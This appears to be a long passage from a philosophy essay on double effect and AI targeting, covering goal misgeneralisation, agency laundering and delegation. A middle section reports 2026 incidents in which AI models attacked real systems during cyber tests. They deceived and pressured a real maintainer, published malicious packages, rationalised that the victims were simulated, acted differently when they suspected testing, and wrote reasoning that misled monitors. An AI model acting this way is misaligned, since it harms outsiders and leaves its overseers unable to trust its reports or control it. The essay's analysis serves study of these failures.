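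A later paper, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), explains why a few unusual cases matter so much. It considers a system whose total reward in any situation lies between 0 and 1. If a share α of the training situations would reveal the difference between the right goal and a wrong one, a system with the wrong goal loses at most α on average. In practice, training finds only a system whose score is within some margin ε of the best possible, so a system with the wrong goal can pass if α is no bigger than ε. For example, if one practice mission in a thousand would expose the wrong goal, and the designers accept any system within half a percentage point of the best score, training does not rule out that goal. The proof shows that misgeneralisation can happen in such cases, but does not show that it will.

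The same researchers studied a remedy in which a second program searches for the situations where the system falls furthest short of the best possible result, then trains it on them. They proved that an ideal version would prevent the problem. In their experiments, existing versions reduced it but did not always remove it. The method also assumes that the reward is reliable in the rare situations, which is not always true.

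A learned goal can also outlast the objective that produced it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 programs to reach objects of a certain colour and shape in simple mazes, most of them in two stages with a separate target for each. They then put 276 pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which object each program went for. The preferences were fairly coherent. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted a program's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the others. Programs also kept valuing what they had learned to value in the first stage after the second, even if it was no longer part of the objective. If this is also true of much more complicated systems, designers who start with no penalty for deaths and add one later may not remove the system's original indifference to them.

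### The radar strike at night

Suppose the designers train the targeting system with a weight of 0.10 per expected death. Plan A outscores Plan B at any weight above about 0.067. At 0.10, Plan A scores 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 and Plan B scores 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40.

In the practice missions, however, the casualty figures came from cameras that couldn't see in the dark. Nobody recorded any deaths at night, so the system got full marks for night plans no matter how many people they killed, and it learned to ignore those deaths.

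| Ranking by | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified objective, at any hour | 0.50 | 0.40 | A |
| Learned goal, by day | 0.50 | 0.40 | A |
| Learned goal, at night | 0.70 | 0.90 | B |

The commander orders a night strike, and the system picks Plan B.

This doesn't quite fit Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation, because the feedback was wrong. The designers wrote one objective and in effect applied another to the night missions. A case that fit better would have working cameras but no night targets near anyone's home. A system that ignored deaths at night would get the same score as one that counted them, and training could produce either. The remedy that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied might help there, provided that the designers could simulate night raids on towns. It wouldn't help with the blind cameras, since the system would still be scored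 wrongly when it practised those raids.

A commander who read the manual would find the weight of 0.10 and work out that the system should choose Plan A. She would be wrong about the system, even though the manual was accurate. She could still catch the fault by scoring the proposed plans herself, because a system that prefers the lower-scoring plan is not following its formula. Her limit of five deaths still works if separate software counts the expected deaths. But if she relies on the trained system to apply the limit, the system might treat a plan that kills forty people at night as one that kills nobody.

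### Which of the two double effect should examine

One reason to examine the specified objective is that somebody chose it. If the intention condition constrains choices, it makes sense to apply it to something a person wrote, could have written differently and had to get approved. Nobody chose the learned goal, which looks more like an equipment fault. If a soldier hits a bystander because the rifle's sight is bent, we don't conclude that the soldier was aiming at the bystander. People can also read the specified objective before they use the system, but they may discover the learned goal only after someone has died.

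The main reason to examine the learned goal is that the system used it to choose the strike. Under the specified objective the technicians would have survived, so that objective cannot explain why they died. If a staff officer had orders to count every death at 0.10 but privately stopped counting deaths after dark, we would judge his recommendation by the reasoning he used, and his orders would only make his conduct look worse. Knowing the learned goal also helps us predict who will be in danger the next time the army attacks at night.

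The test for functional intention supports this. At night, if we guarantee the technicians' deaths under Plan A, its score rises from 0.70 to 0.90, the same as Plan B's. So the system intends their deaths, in the functional sense, but not those of the two bystanders. Indifference to deaths alone would not produce this intention. Suppose three shopkeepers were sleeping in the block instead of the technicians. Their deaths wouldn't help, so bombing the radar alone would score 0.70, and so would bombing the block as well. With no reason to spare the shopkeepers, the system might kill them by choosing arbitrarily between the plans, but it wouldn't intend their deaths. The system's indifference at night is a failure of proportionality, while the advantage Plan B gets from the technicians' deaths violates the intention condition.

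The specified objective counts that advantage too. With a weight of 0.10, Plan B still wins whenever killing the three technicians adds more than 0.30 to the chance of success. If Plan A had only a 0.55 chance of working, it would score 0.35 against Plan B's 0.40, and a system that followed its formula would kill the technicians at noon. So the designers can't cite the specified objective as evidence that they ruled out using people's deaths. They only penalized it, and the training fault removed the penalty at night.

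The learned goal is therefore the better guide for judging the strike, because a judgment under double effect depends on what the deaths contributed to the choice that somebody or something actually made. The specified objective matters more when judging the designers, along with their general intentions and what they knew about the cameras. If they knew that the cameras could not see at night and released the system anyway, they accepted that it might not count deaths at night.

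The learned goal may also be less definite than it appears in the table. The system might have learned to ignore deaths at night, or in dark images, or whenever the casualty camera returns a blank. All three fit the training equally well and would produce different behavior only in unusual conditions, such as heavy smoke at midday. The system picks Plan B in this strike under any of the three. But "the goal the system learned" is sometimes a family of goals, and a verdict that depends on which one is real may have no firm basis.

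### The 2026 cybersecurity tests

The wish, the objective, the goal and the instruction seem to have differed in a real case in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, was testing how well several AI models could break into computer networks. In the most serious run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, to accept it. AISI reported that no real-world harm resulted (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026).

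AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gave the models open internet access and switched off some of their safety filters to measure what they could do, including whether criminals could misuse them. Its instruction to the model was narrower: retrieve a hidden piece of data, known as a flag, from a simulated network. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that nobody told the models to stay off the internet. Some of the tasks also had no apparent solution because the testers had configured them wrongly. AISI had not forbidden deceiving strangers either, and told Cyber Daily that the need for such instructions had not been clear "when using models with alignment training". The testers relied on the developer's training to supply limits they hadn't stated, as a commander relies on the decency of a staff officer.

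Anthropic wanted a model that is good at difficult tasks and also behaves well when other protections fail. It has not published the full objective it trained Mythos 5 on, so it is hard to say whether that objective captured both aims. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

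Anthropic had similar trouble in tests it ran itself. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, analyses four incidents in which the company's models got into other people's systems during exercises built by an outside partner. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed. Anthropic had left the exercises open-ended and prescribed no method, and the prompts didn't say which systems were in scope.

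The model seems to have been pursuing the flag and very little else. Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task, or of attempts to evade oversight. In one of the other incidents, an unreleased research model attacked systems belonging to strangers after its target machine had shut down. Researchers replayed the run with a new instruction that let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. It then gave up every time within four turns of finding the target down. So the attack was probably a means of finishing the exercise, not something the model was inclined to do for its own sake.

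It is unclear whether the fault was in the training objective or in what the model learned from it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the full report on the AISI incident, suggests that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them complete the task, though it calls its evidence for this indirect. Anthropic, which can see its own training data, found such reasoning in training transcripts, but the rate did not increase as training went on, and the company could not identify a single cause.

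### What the model answered and what it did

In both investigations, researchers replayed the incidents with some details changed. During a long task, software periodically condenses the record of a model's work into a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues stopped Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, such as that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Then they either let the model continue with simulated tools that couldn't reach anyone or asked it directly about the situation.

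With about four clarifications, the model was more likely than not to answer that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it continued the task instead, it kept attacking in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications in the summary. With an added section that told it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the main comparison showed some version of this gap between what they answered and what they did.

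The evidence does not establish that Mythos 5 attacked a man it knew to be real. The model had not been asked whether he was real when it attacked, and asking may have changed what it took into account. The size of the gap also depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, only Mythos 5 and two other models showed a clear gap. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's alignment training may carry over well to direct questions and less well to long, difficult tasks. That would be a kind of misgeneralisation, in which the model learned to give the right answer about harm without learning to act on it.

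Anthropic's replays of the software package incident gave a similar result. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger evidence that it was on the real internet led it to write that this might be so in about 88% of replays, up from 11%. It still went ahead in about 45%, whatever the evidence. When told outright that the server was live on the public internet, it abandoned that route in every replay, although in 22% it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it was the latest message, and 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. This may partly explain why AISI's clarifications, which were in a summary of past work, had so little effect.

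The plan was to get code into the maintainer's project by deceiving him, so on Quinn's version of double effect the attack used him, whether or not harming him helped the plan. Mythos 5's apparent excuse was that he was a simulated character. Suppose a contractor hired to test the locks at a company's office breaks into the house next door, having persuaded himself that the people inside are actors. He doesn't intend to rob a real family, because he believes there isn't one, but he should have known better from the evidence he had. McMahan would keep these two verdicts separate.

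The contractor's excuse is much worse if he believes it only because it lets him carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models used when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all of them favoured the answer that he was simulated. The most common was that his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers' projects do too. Mythos 5 used this argument in 90% of its answers. If a plan can produce the beliefs that excuse it, those beliefs tell us little about whether the plan was acceptable. It seems fairer to look at what the conduct depended on. Whether the maintainer was real made little difference to what the model did, so harm to a real person was neither sought nor avoided, much like the shopkeepers' deaths at night. But the plan depended on his cooperation, as Plan B depends on the technicians' deaths.

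Neither the testers nor Anthropic intended any of this, so on the person-by-person view they meet the intention condition. They may still have been careless, because each relied on the other's precautions. They can't plead the same ignorance next time, and neither can the commander who learns only after the strike why Plan B ranked first.

### Finding out what a system has learned

If the learned goal matters, we need a way to discover it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to systems that act on their own. In practice, researchers vary the situation and watch what the system does, read the reasoning it writes down, and examine its internal workings.

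An engineer could find the targeting system's fault by running the same pair of plans twice and changing only the clock. But she would have to think of changing the clock, because ten thousand daytime missions would all agree with the specified objective. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the general problem that two goals can produce the same behaviour throughout training and different behaviour outside it. In April 2026, Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models follow their intended goals and found no confirmed sabotage. Three months later, AISI discovered the incident in a kind of test that nobody had designed to look for it. Anthropic's checks before release had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about what was real and had no permitted solution.

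Järviniemi and colleagues then built a test with 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of its runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 8% for Anthropic's older Opus 4.8. Anthropic's newest models did so in 1% or less. These low figures are hard to interpret because the newer models were much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never delivered any code, but the main reason it gave was practical obstacles to the attack. Its behaviour alone does not distinguish it from a model that refused because the attack was wrong.

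That difference shows up only in the models' written reasoning, which is why researchers rely on it so heavily. Järviniemi and colleagues say they couldn't have understood the incident at all without it. But this reasoning can mislead. In July, Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation and said it should not have used what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

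Part of its reason was that separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each result from the package incident on its own, judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated about 1% of them that way. It also acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when a question came with a promise that its operators wouldn't see the answer, compared with 13% without the promise. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or cut down its actions in 7%. Software that checks models' reasoning for signs of trouble would have missed this incident, because the software accepted the reasoning too.

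Researchers can study a model's internals instead of relying on what it reports, but the results so far are tentative. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. Of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, 44 (19%) came with internal activity that the tool translated as "this is real" or something similar. The tool's translations are sometimes made up, and Anthropic treats the finding as weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't write down. Such methods are easier to check in small environments. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation*, researchers had a language model navigate a grid. They could partly decode a rough map, the goal's location and the next few moves from its internals, and its actions were broadly consistent with what they decoded.

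Even a reliable tool of this sort could lead someone to the wrong conclusion about the targeting system. Suppose an engineer finds that the system represents the technicians' deaths when it plans a night strike. She might find this reassuring, but the system has to represent their deaths to predict that nobody will repair the radar, and it could do so without counting them against the plan. She would need to apply Bennett's test to the system's internals, by changing that representation and checking whether Plan B's score falls.

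## The view that intention should be replaced by another test

An engineer may have to alter a trained targeting system's internal workings to learn whether the technicians' deaths raised Plan B's score. Several philosophers and lawyers think that right and wrong shouldn't depend on discoveries of this kind, even when the agent is a person. They want to protect people from being killed for a good cause by using tests that don't depend on anyone's intention. If one of these tests works, we don't need to decide whose intention counts.

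### An intention that somebody could have had

The law professor Sherry Colb proposed such a test in a posthumous article. Dorf (2023) reports in *Sherry Colb's Penultimate Article* that she asked whether a permissible intention could plausibly explain the act. If none could, the act is wrong, however much good it does. Otherwise, it is permissible as long as the harm is proportionate to the expected benefit.

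Under Colb's test, a permissible purpose must be able to explain the act, but nobody has to have had that purpose. Colb accepted that an officer may order a proportionate raid on a military target even if he secretly likes the idea of killing civilians, as long as he has done what he can to reduce casualties. Johnson (2025), in *Race and a Revised Doctrine of Double Effect*, illustrates the test with Dudley and Stephens, two shipwrecked sailors whom an English court convicted of murder in 1884 for killing and eating their cabin boy. They would have passed if they had thrown him overboard to keep the lifeboat from capsizing, whatever they felt about him, but they fail because no permissible purpose could explain killing him for food.

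The philosopher William FitzPatrick had already defended a similar view. He holds that an act is permissible if it has a justification that a good person could act on without intending anything illicit as a means, because to justify an act is to show that a decent person could do it for the reasons given.

A decent planner could bomb the radar to destroy it, but could have no comparable reason to bomb the block. The added strike therefore fails Colb's test before anyone has to consider whether five deaths are too many. Plan C still has to be judged on proportionality, because destroying the backup generator is useful in itself. The test distinguishes two plans that both score 0.80, and the result is the same whether a staff officer or the system chose the plan.

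This verdict treats the strike on the block as a separate act. A lawyer for the army might instead describe Plan B as a single raid to silence a radar, which is a permissible purpose. But Colb also held that an act is wrong if the agent could pursue the permissible purpose without the same harm. Apart from any help the deaths provide, Plan B has the same 0.70 chance of success as Plan A and kills three more people. The revised formula, which estimates each plan's success as if every civilian were unharmed, in effect programs Colb's test.

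Frugé (2019), in *Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect*, argues that FitzPatrick's version of the doctrine leads to a contradiction. In his example, two pilots bomb the same munitions factory, one to cripple the enemy's war effort and the other to kill the civilians nearby. FitzPatrick permits both raids, because somebody could have flown even the second pilot's raid for a good reason. But somebody could also have flown the first pilot's raid for a bad reason. If a possible good intention is enough to make a raid permissible, Frugé says, a possible bad one should be enough to make it impermissible, so the same raid would be both permissible and impermissible.

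FitzPatrick's defenders can reasonably reply that a bad justification for an act doesn't undermine a sound one, just as a bad argument for a conclusion doesn't undermine a good argument for it. A surgeon could take out an appendix for the pleasure of causing pain, but that is no reason to leave the appendix in. Frugé's objection also wouldn't help justify Plan B, because no good intention could explain the strike on the block.

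The larger problem is that Colb and FitzPatrick have to give the same verdict on McMahan's tactical bomber and his terror bomber, because both hit the same target. On their view, terror bombing remains wrong only where no other aim could explain the choice of target, as when a pilot bombs a residential district. Plan D, the strike on the radar at an hour when the technicians are working on it, could be permissible or not. If cloud would hide the radar at every other hour, someone could choose that hour innocently, and the strike might be permissible even if the system chose the hour to catch the technicians.

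Johnson objects to ignoring actual motives, and her main example is the death penalty. A prosecutor may seek it only on a short list of grounds. If one of them applies but the prosecutor seeks death out of racial hatred, Colb's test would still allow it because an acceptable reason exists. Colb did make exceptions for racial discrimination by employers, by lawyers choosing jurors and by police officers stopping drivers, because almost any excuse will do there and the test would rule out nothing. Johnson answers that the number of available excuses can't be what matters. She prefers an idea from Colb's earlier work, that singling people out for a bad reason harms them in itself.

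Both points apply to targeting. If an army lists enough buildings as possible hideouts, it will have an innocent explanation for nearly any strike, and by Colb's reasoning we would have to look for the real one. If a system choosing among radars equally worth hitting always picked one with technicians nearby, each strike would have an innocent explanation, and we could tell only from the pattern that the technicians were dying because of their skill.

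### Intention as a matter of blame and character

Johnson also thinks an officer who bombs a factory with the hidden aim of killing civilians is worse than one who regrets their deaths. The blog post *Intentionally targeting civilians and proportionality (in general and in Israel and Gaza)* suggests that Colb might have agreed that the first officer is a worse person but denied that his raid was any less permissible.

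Scanlon's criticism of double effect rests on the same distinction. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), he explains the wrongness of terror bombing without mentioning intention. On his account, war permits destructive force only for the sake of a military advantage, such as the loss of enemy weapons, and civilian deaths don't count as one, however useful they are. The strike on the block fails this test too. But the natural explanation for why useful deaths don't count is that civilians aren't there for an army to use, which is close to Quinn's reason for objecting to direct agency.

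Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, agrees with Scanlon that intentions never settle what is permissible, but finds flaws in the best-known arguments for this view, including the charge that double effect confuses two kinds of judgement and Thomson's complaint that it is odd for a pilot to consult his own intentions. Markoč thinks the strongest evidence for the view is that every attempt to show that intentions do matter has failed. Moschella replies that double effect looks arbitrary to critics such as Scanlon because they take it out of the moral theory it belongs to. This is a fair defence for people who accept that theory, but it gives others little reason to accept it.

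Some of the most persuasive cases against intention come from medicine. Frances Kamm argues that if death is a lesser evil for a patient than her pain, a doctor may intentionally cause her death, just as he may intentionally cause a brief pain to prevent a coma. Frugé points out that this reasoning is weaker for air strikes, where the people harmed, such as the radar technicians, are not the ones who benefit.

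Roughley goes further than Scanlon and rejects two claims that defenders of double effect often conflate. The claims are that if an agent merely accepts a harm, the harm is easier to justify, and that if the harm is forbidden, the agent is less responsible for it. Roughley ties responsibility to control, and control to how likely the agent thinks the harm is. A tactical bomber who is certain that the children will die is therefore as responsible for their deaths as a terror bomber. We tend to think otherwise because people usually expect to achieve what they aim at, while side effects are often only risks.

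On this account, a commander who expects all five people to die under Plan B is as responsible for the bystanders as for the technicians. The account also treats Plans B and C as equal unless some other principle distinguishes them, since they kill the same number of people for the same gain. It gives up more than Colb or Scanlon does, because both of them can still condemn Plan B.

Roughley thinks we may judge people's attitudes, mainly because attitudes show how someone is likely to act in other situations. But intending harm isn't always a worse sign than foreseeing it. A tactical bomber who foresees that children will die, but doesn't intend their deaths, may be ready to kill any number of them if he cares nothing for them.

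The same is true of targeting systems. A system that estimates success as if every civilian were unharmed, and subtracts nothing for deaths, would never rely on a death. But it would kill forty bystanders to raise its chance of success by one percentage point. The original formula subtracts 0.02 for each death, so it would require a gain of more than 80 percentage points. The system without the penalty meets the intention condition but is far more dangerous to people nearby.

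### Care for the people one will harm

Walzer keeps the intention condition and adds a duty to accept risk in order to reduce foreseen harm. His examples include the Free French airmen of the Second World War, who flew low over targets in occupied France to bomb more accurately, although this put them in more danger.

An army that uses an unmanned aircraft can't cite a pilot's safety to justify risk to civilians, because nobody is aboard. It can cite only money, time and the chance of success. That ought to make Walzer's duty more demanding, since a drone can fly low or circle until passers-by have left.

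In the radar example, sparing the technicians lowers the chance of success by 0.20. Sparing the three passers-by under Plan C lowers it by the same amount, so a duty of care gives the army the same reason to avoid either plan. A terror bomber could even be careful in his way, by flying low to make sure he kills no more people than he needs to frighten the government. Walzer's duty is a good addition to the intention condition but can't replace it.

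Gould, in *Rethinking Intention and Double Effect*, accepts that intending a harm differs from foreseeing it, but finds double effect "too permissive" because it stresses intention so heavily. He uses Bratman's example of a marathon runner who knows that the race will wear down his shoes. The runner doesn't intend to wear them down, but he does so intentionally. Gould thinks planners are likewise responsible for the civilians they knowingly kill, and that even permissible injuries call for reparation.

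Reparation has the advantage of not depending on whose intention counts. The army would owe something to the bystanders' families as well as the technicians', and nobody would need to inspect the system to find out why it chose Plan B. But reparation comes after the strike. It could influence the commander's choice beforehand only by making deaths more expensive, and it would do so for all five deaths alike.

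### Judging the risk instead of the strike

We could also judge whether the people who build and use a system impose a fair risk on others, instead of judging single strikes. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, start with the example of a bridge, which has to meet a tolerance level, the degree of reliability we can reasonably require of it. If the bridge falls because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, she is to blame, but perhaps nobody is if it falls in a flood expected once in 300 years.

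Simpson and Müller apply this to autonomous weapons, which will sometimes attack civilians by mistake. They require that the weapons put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as is technologically feasible. If a weapon meets this standard, there may be no one to blame for some of the civilian deaths it causes. Governments therefore have a duty to test and license these weapons, much as they do with drugs.

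They also care about how the risk is distributed. They discuss James Lenman's example, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everybody's risk and leaves 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11, but by raising the risk for a million people to 1 in 100,000. Many of us would object to the second policy, because those million people could fairly complain that others were safer at their expense.

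This gives the technicians a complaint that doesn't depend on anybody's intention. Suppose that an army replaces its human planners with the targeting system, with these results over a whole war:

| Group | People | Risk of death with human planners | Risk of death with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair technicians | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Other civilians | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
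| Expected deaths | | 101 | 60 |

The system saves 41 lives, but each technician is ten times more likely to die. A test based only on the total would permit the system, while one that required it to be justified to each person would not.

But the complaint disappears if the technicians' risk also falls, say to 1 in 1,250. They would still be dying because their deaths were useful, but everyone would be safer than before. Simpson and Müller's second condition might then require the army to remove the advantage that the formula gets from killing them, since engineers could easily do so. It would be harder to say how many failed missions the army must accept as a result. Their account is also mainly about malfunctions, and nothing malfunctions when the system picks Plan B. It applies to the human decision to license and use a kind of weapon, and much less to a particular strike.

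Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, take a similar approach to law. They worry that, because many legal rules depend on what the wrongdoer intended, people could escape liability by using programs that intend nothing. Legal rules often consider a person's state of mind in order to protect liberty, for instance so that speakers don't censor themselves for fear of being sued. Since a program has no liberty to protect, Ayres and Balkin would hold the people who design and use it to a standard of reasonable care. Where a legal rule requires an intention, they would presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does.

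Their examples are defamation and copyright, where the presumption makes sense. Under double effect, it would erase the distinction between intended harm and foreseeable side effects. The bystanders' deaths under Plan A are as foreseeable as the technicians' deaths under Plan B, so the system would count as intending both. Likewise, any tactical bombing that foreseeably kills civilians would count as terror bombing.

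*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a more selective approach, with factors for deciding when the law should, for a particular purpose, treat an AI system's conduct as intentional without treating the system as a legal person. These factors could separate Plan B from Plan C only if one of them were whether the harm helped the system reach its goal, which would in effect restore the intention condition.

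A standard of reasonable care has its own difficulty, because designers can say that nobody could have predicted what their system did. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, argues that this excuse misplaces responsibility when it rests on how new or obscure the route to the harm was. By that reasoning, the designers of the targeting system couldn't excuse themselves by saying they had never heard of the technicians.

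Ayres and Balkin add that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by using a machine in place of a person. If the army would have been responsible for a staff officer who recommended Plan B, it is responsible for the system that ranked Plan B first. This removes one reason to prefer the machine. But the rule determines only who is liable and how careful they must be, and a careful army with enough money to pay the families could still choose Plan B.

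## Delegation as a way to avoid intending harm

Ayres and Balkin want to stop people from escaping liability by using programs that intend nothing. Double effect creates a similar temptation. The intention condition forbids little when an order is vague, so a commander who would welcome useful deaths has a reason to give vague orders. She might also delegate to hide a purpose she already has, or to feel less bad about the result. Using a machine could achieve any one of these aims without the other two.

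### Agency laundering

Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, describe a wrong that they call agency laundering, which means escaping responsibility for one's decision by presenting it as the work of a machine or procedure. They compare it to money laundering, in which a criminal mixes illegal cash with the takings of an honest business. On their definition, a person launders her agency if all of these are true:

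1. She is morally responsible for some area of decisions.
2. She gives a process, a person or some other entity a part in causing what happens there.
3. She credits it, openly or by implication, with morally relevant qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. In this way she obscures how much of what happens is her own doing.
5. As a result, she fails to account properly for events she is responsible for.

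Their first example involves no technology. A university department chair controls the curriculum and wants to abolish phlogiston studies. She could do it herself, but to avoid a row with the phlogiston scholars, she gives the decision to a committee whose members she knows all want the subject gone. When the scholars complain, she says that the committee decided. The committee did make the change, but the curriculum is her job. By appointing a committee, she implies that its members will weigh the evidence fairly, so nobody sees that she fixed the result or thinks to ask for her reasons.

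Honest delegation can meet the first four conditions. Suppose a different chair knows that any committee would abolish phlogiston studies, but appoints one because she believes in running the department democratically. She owes her colleagues an explanation for appointing the committee, and she can give it. The scheming chair owes them an explanation for abolishing the subject, and she set up the committee to avoid giving one. For Rubel and colleagues, being responsible for something means that others may fairly ask for your reasons and intentions, and laundering stops them from asking.

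A commander who knew the formula and wanted the technicians dead could copy the scheming chair. She would point the system at this radar, set the limit at five, let it select Plan B and tell the families that the computer had ranked it first. She might fool an investigator, but her plan would still include the deaths, as the terror bomber's does, so she would fail the intention condition.

The definition also covers people who have no bad intention to hide. In 2017, journalists at ProPublica found that Facebook's advertising system let them aim adverts at users in a category called "Jew hater". The category had about 2,200 members, too few for an effective campaign, so the system suggested adding other categories, such as "Second Amendment". Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said the company had never intended or anticipated such a use. Rubel and colleagues think this was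 no doubt true but still count the case as laundering. Facebook had chosen to let algorithms create the categories and to employ as few people as possible to check them, and blaming the algorithm did not explain either choice.

They don't think automation is suspect in itself. Uber's app keeps drivers working by reminding them how close they are to an earnings target, and since the company is open about this, they don't call it laundering. They do object to how Uber presented its higher "surge" fares. Co-founder Travis Kalanick said the market set the price, but Uber had built the system that turned demand into fares, and it used the prospect of those fares to get drivers onto the road.

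"The system ranked it first" is much like Kalanick's answer. If the commander in the radar example says it to the technicians' families, she isn't lying, and she meets the intention condition because she didn't intend the deaths. But she can still be laundering her agency, because the families can fairly ask why she relied on a ranking she couldn't explain, and telling them what she didn't intend doesn't answer that.

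### The moral buffer

A machine can also make people feel more distant from the harmful results of what they do. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, calls this distance a moral buffer. Her main examples are weapons and medical systems, and she describes several ways an interface can create such a buffer.

The simplest way to distance people from the harm they cause is to keep the victim out of sight. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told people to give electric shocks to a "learner", who was an actor. By Cummings's account, 70% refused when they could see the learner, but only 35% did when he was out of contact. Interface designers can also make a grim task look cheerful. Cummings found a tool for planning military missions whose help feature was a happy cartoon dog.

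When a machine does a great deal and explains very little, its users start to treat it as if it had a will of its own. Airline pilots ask of their flight computers, "Why did it do that?" People also stop checking a machine that is usually right, a habit researchers call automation bias. In one experiment that Cummings cites, 39 of 40 people followed wrong instructions from an automated aid although they had contrary evidence and could have checked. Time pressure makes checking harder. In Iraq, the operators of American Patriot missiles had ten seconds to veto the computer's choice.

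Cummings illustrates the result with APACHE, a system that hospitals use to estimate when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it only to give advice. But a tired doctor who has seen it make many good recommendations may begin to feel that the computer, not she, decided to turn off the life support.

Cummings presents the buffer as a possibility, and most of her evidence comes from experiments on other subjects. Milgram's participants didn't use a computer, and the 40 people who worked with the automated aid monitored gauges and made no decisions about killing. The idea is plausible, but her paper doesn't measure how strong the effect is in a military control room. One study she cites suggests a remedy: people in a flight simulator relied less blindly on automation when they knew they would have to justify their decisions.

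The operator in the radar example has an almost perfect buffer, since "Plan B, within limits" leaves out both the people in the block and the reason for hitting it. But her feelings don't settle what she intends, any more than the terror bomber's do. The buffer matters to double effect because an operator who feels that the computer is in charge is less likely to ask why Plan B came first, and if she never asks, the technicians' deaths never enter her plan.

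### When the nearest human gets the blame

Laundering and buffering both make someone look or feel less responsible, but the opposite can happen to the person closest to the machine. Elish (2019) names *Moral Crumple Zones* after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the human operator of an automated system may take the moral and legal blame for a failure the operator could barely control, which protects the technology's reputation.

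Elish's main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers clearing a blocked pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a valve then stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no instrument that directly showed the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they turned off the emergency pumps.

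Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* was blaming the accident mainly on human error. The operators certainly made it worse, but they acted on misleading instruments, and the plant's managers had tolerated problems with the pipe for weeks and cut corners on testing valves. Elish argues that the public story narrowed to the last people who touched the controls.

The operator in the radar example could easily receive the same treatment, since she launched the strike, and a superior could even arrange this deliberately. Rubel and colleagues' definition covers laundering through a person as well as a machine, so a commander could say that a trained human had reviewed and approved every strike, knowing that the operator had neither the time nor the information to refuse.

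### What people ask for when they can be vague

Economists studied how delegation can make selfish choices morally easier before anyone tested this with AI. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber had people either decide how much money to share with a recipient or hire agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, often close to nothing.

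In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher let a participant either choose between a fair and an unfair division of money or delegate the choice to someone who also stood to gain from the unfair one. The losers could then pay to punish people. When the second person chose the unfair division, that person received most of the punishment, and avoiding punishment was a strong motive for delegating. A simple measure of responsibility predicted punishment better than a measure of intention did. So a person can shift blame by delegating without having intended anything different.

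Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, published in *Nature*, tested what happens when the delegate is a machine. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest person could expect to earn about 35 cents, while someone who reported a 6 every time would earn 60. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine report them after instructing it in one of three ways.

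| Who reported the rolls | What the participant had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Report each roll | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | State which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine that learned from examples | Choose one of three sets of sample reports, from honest to all sixes | About 50% |
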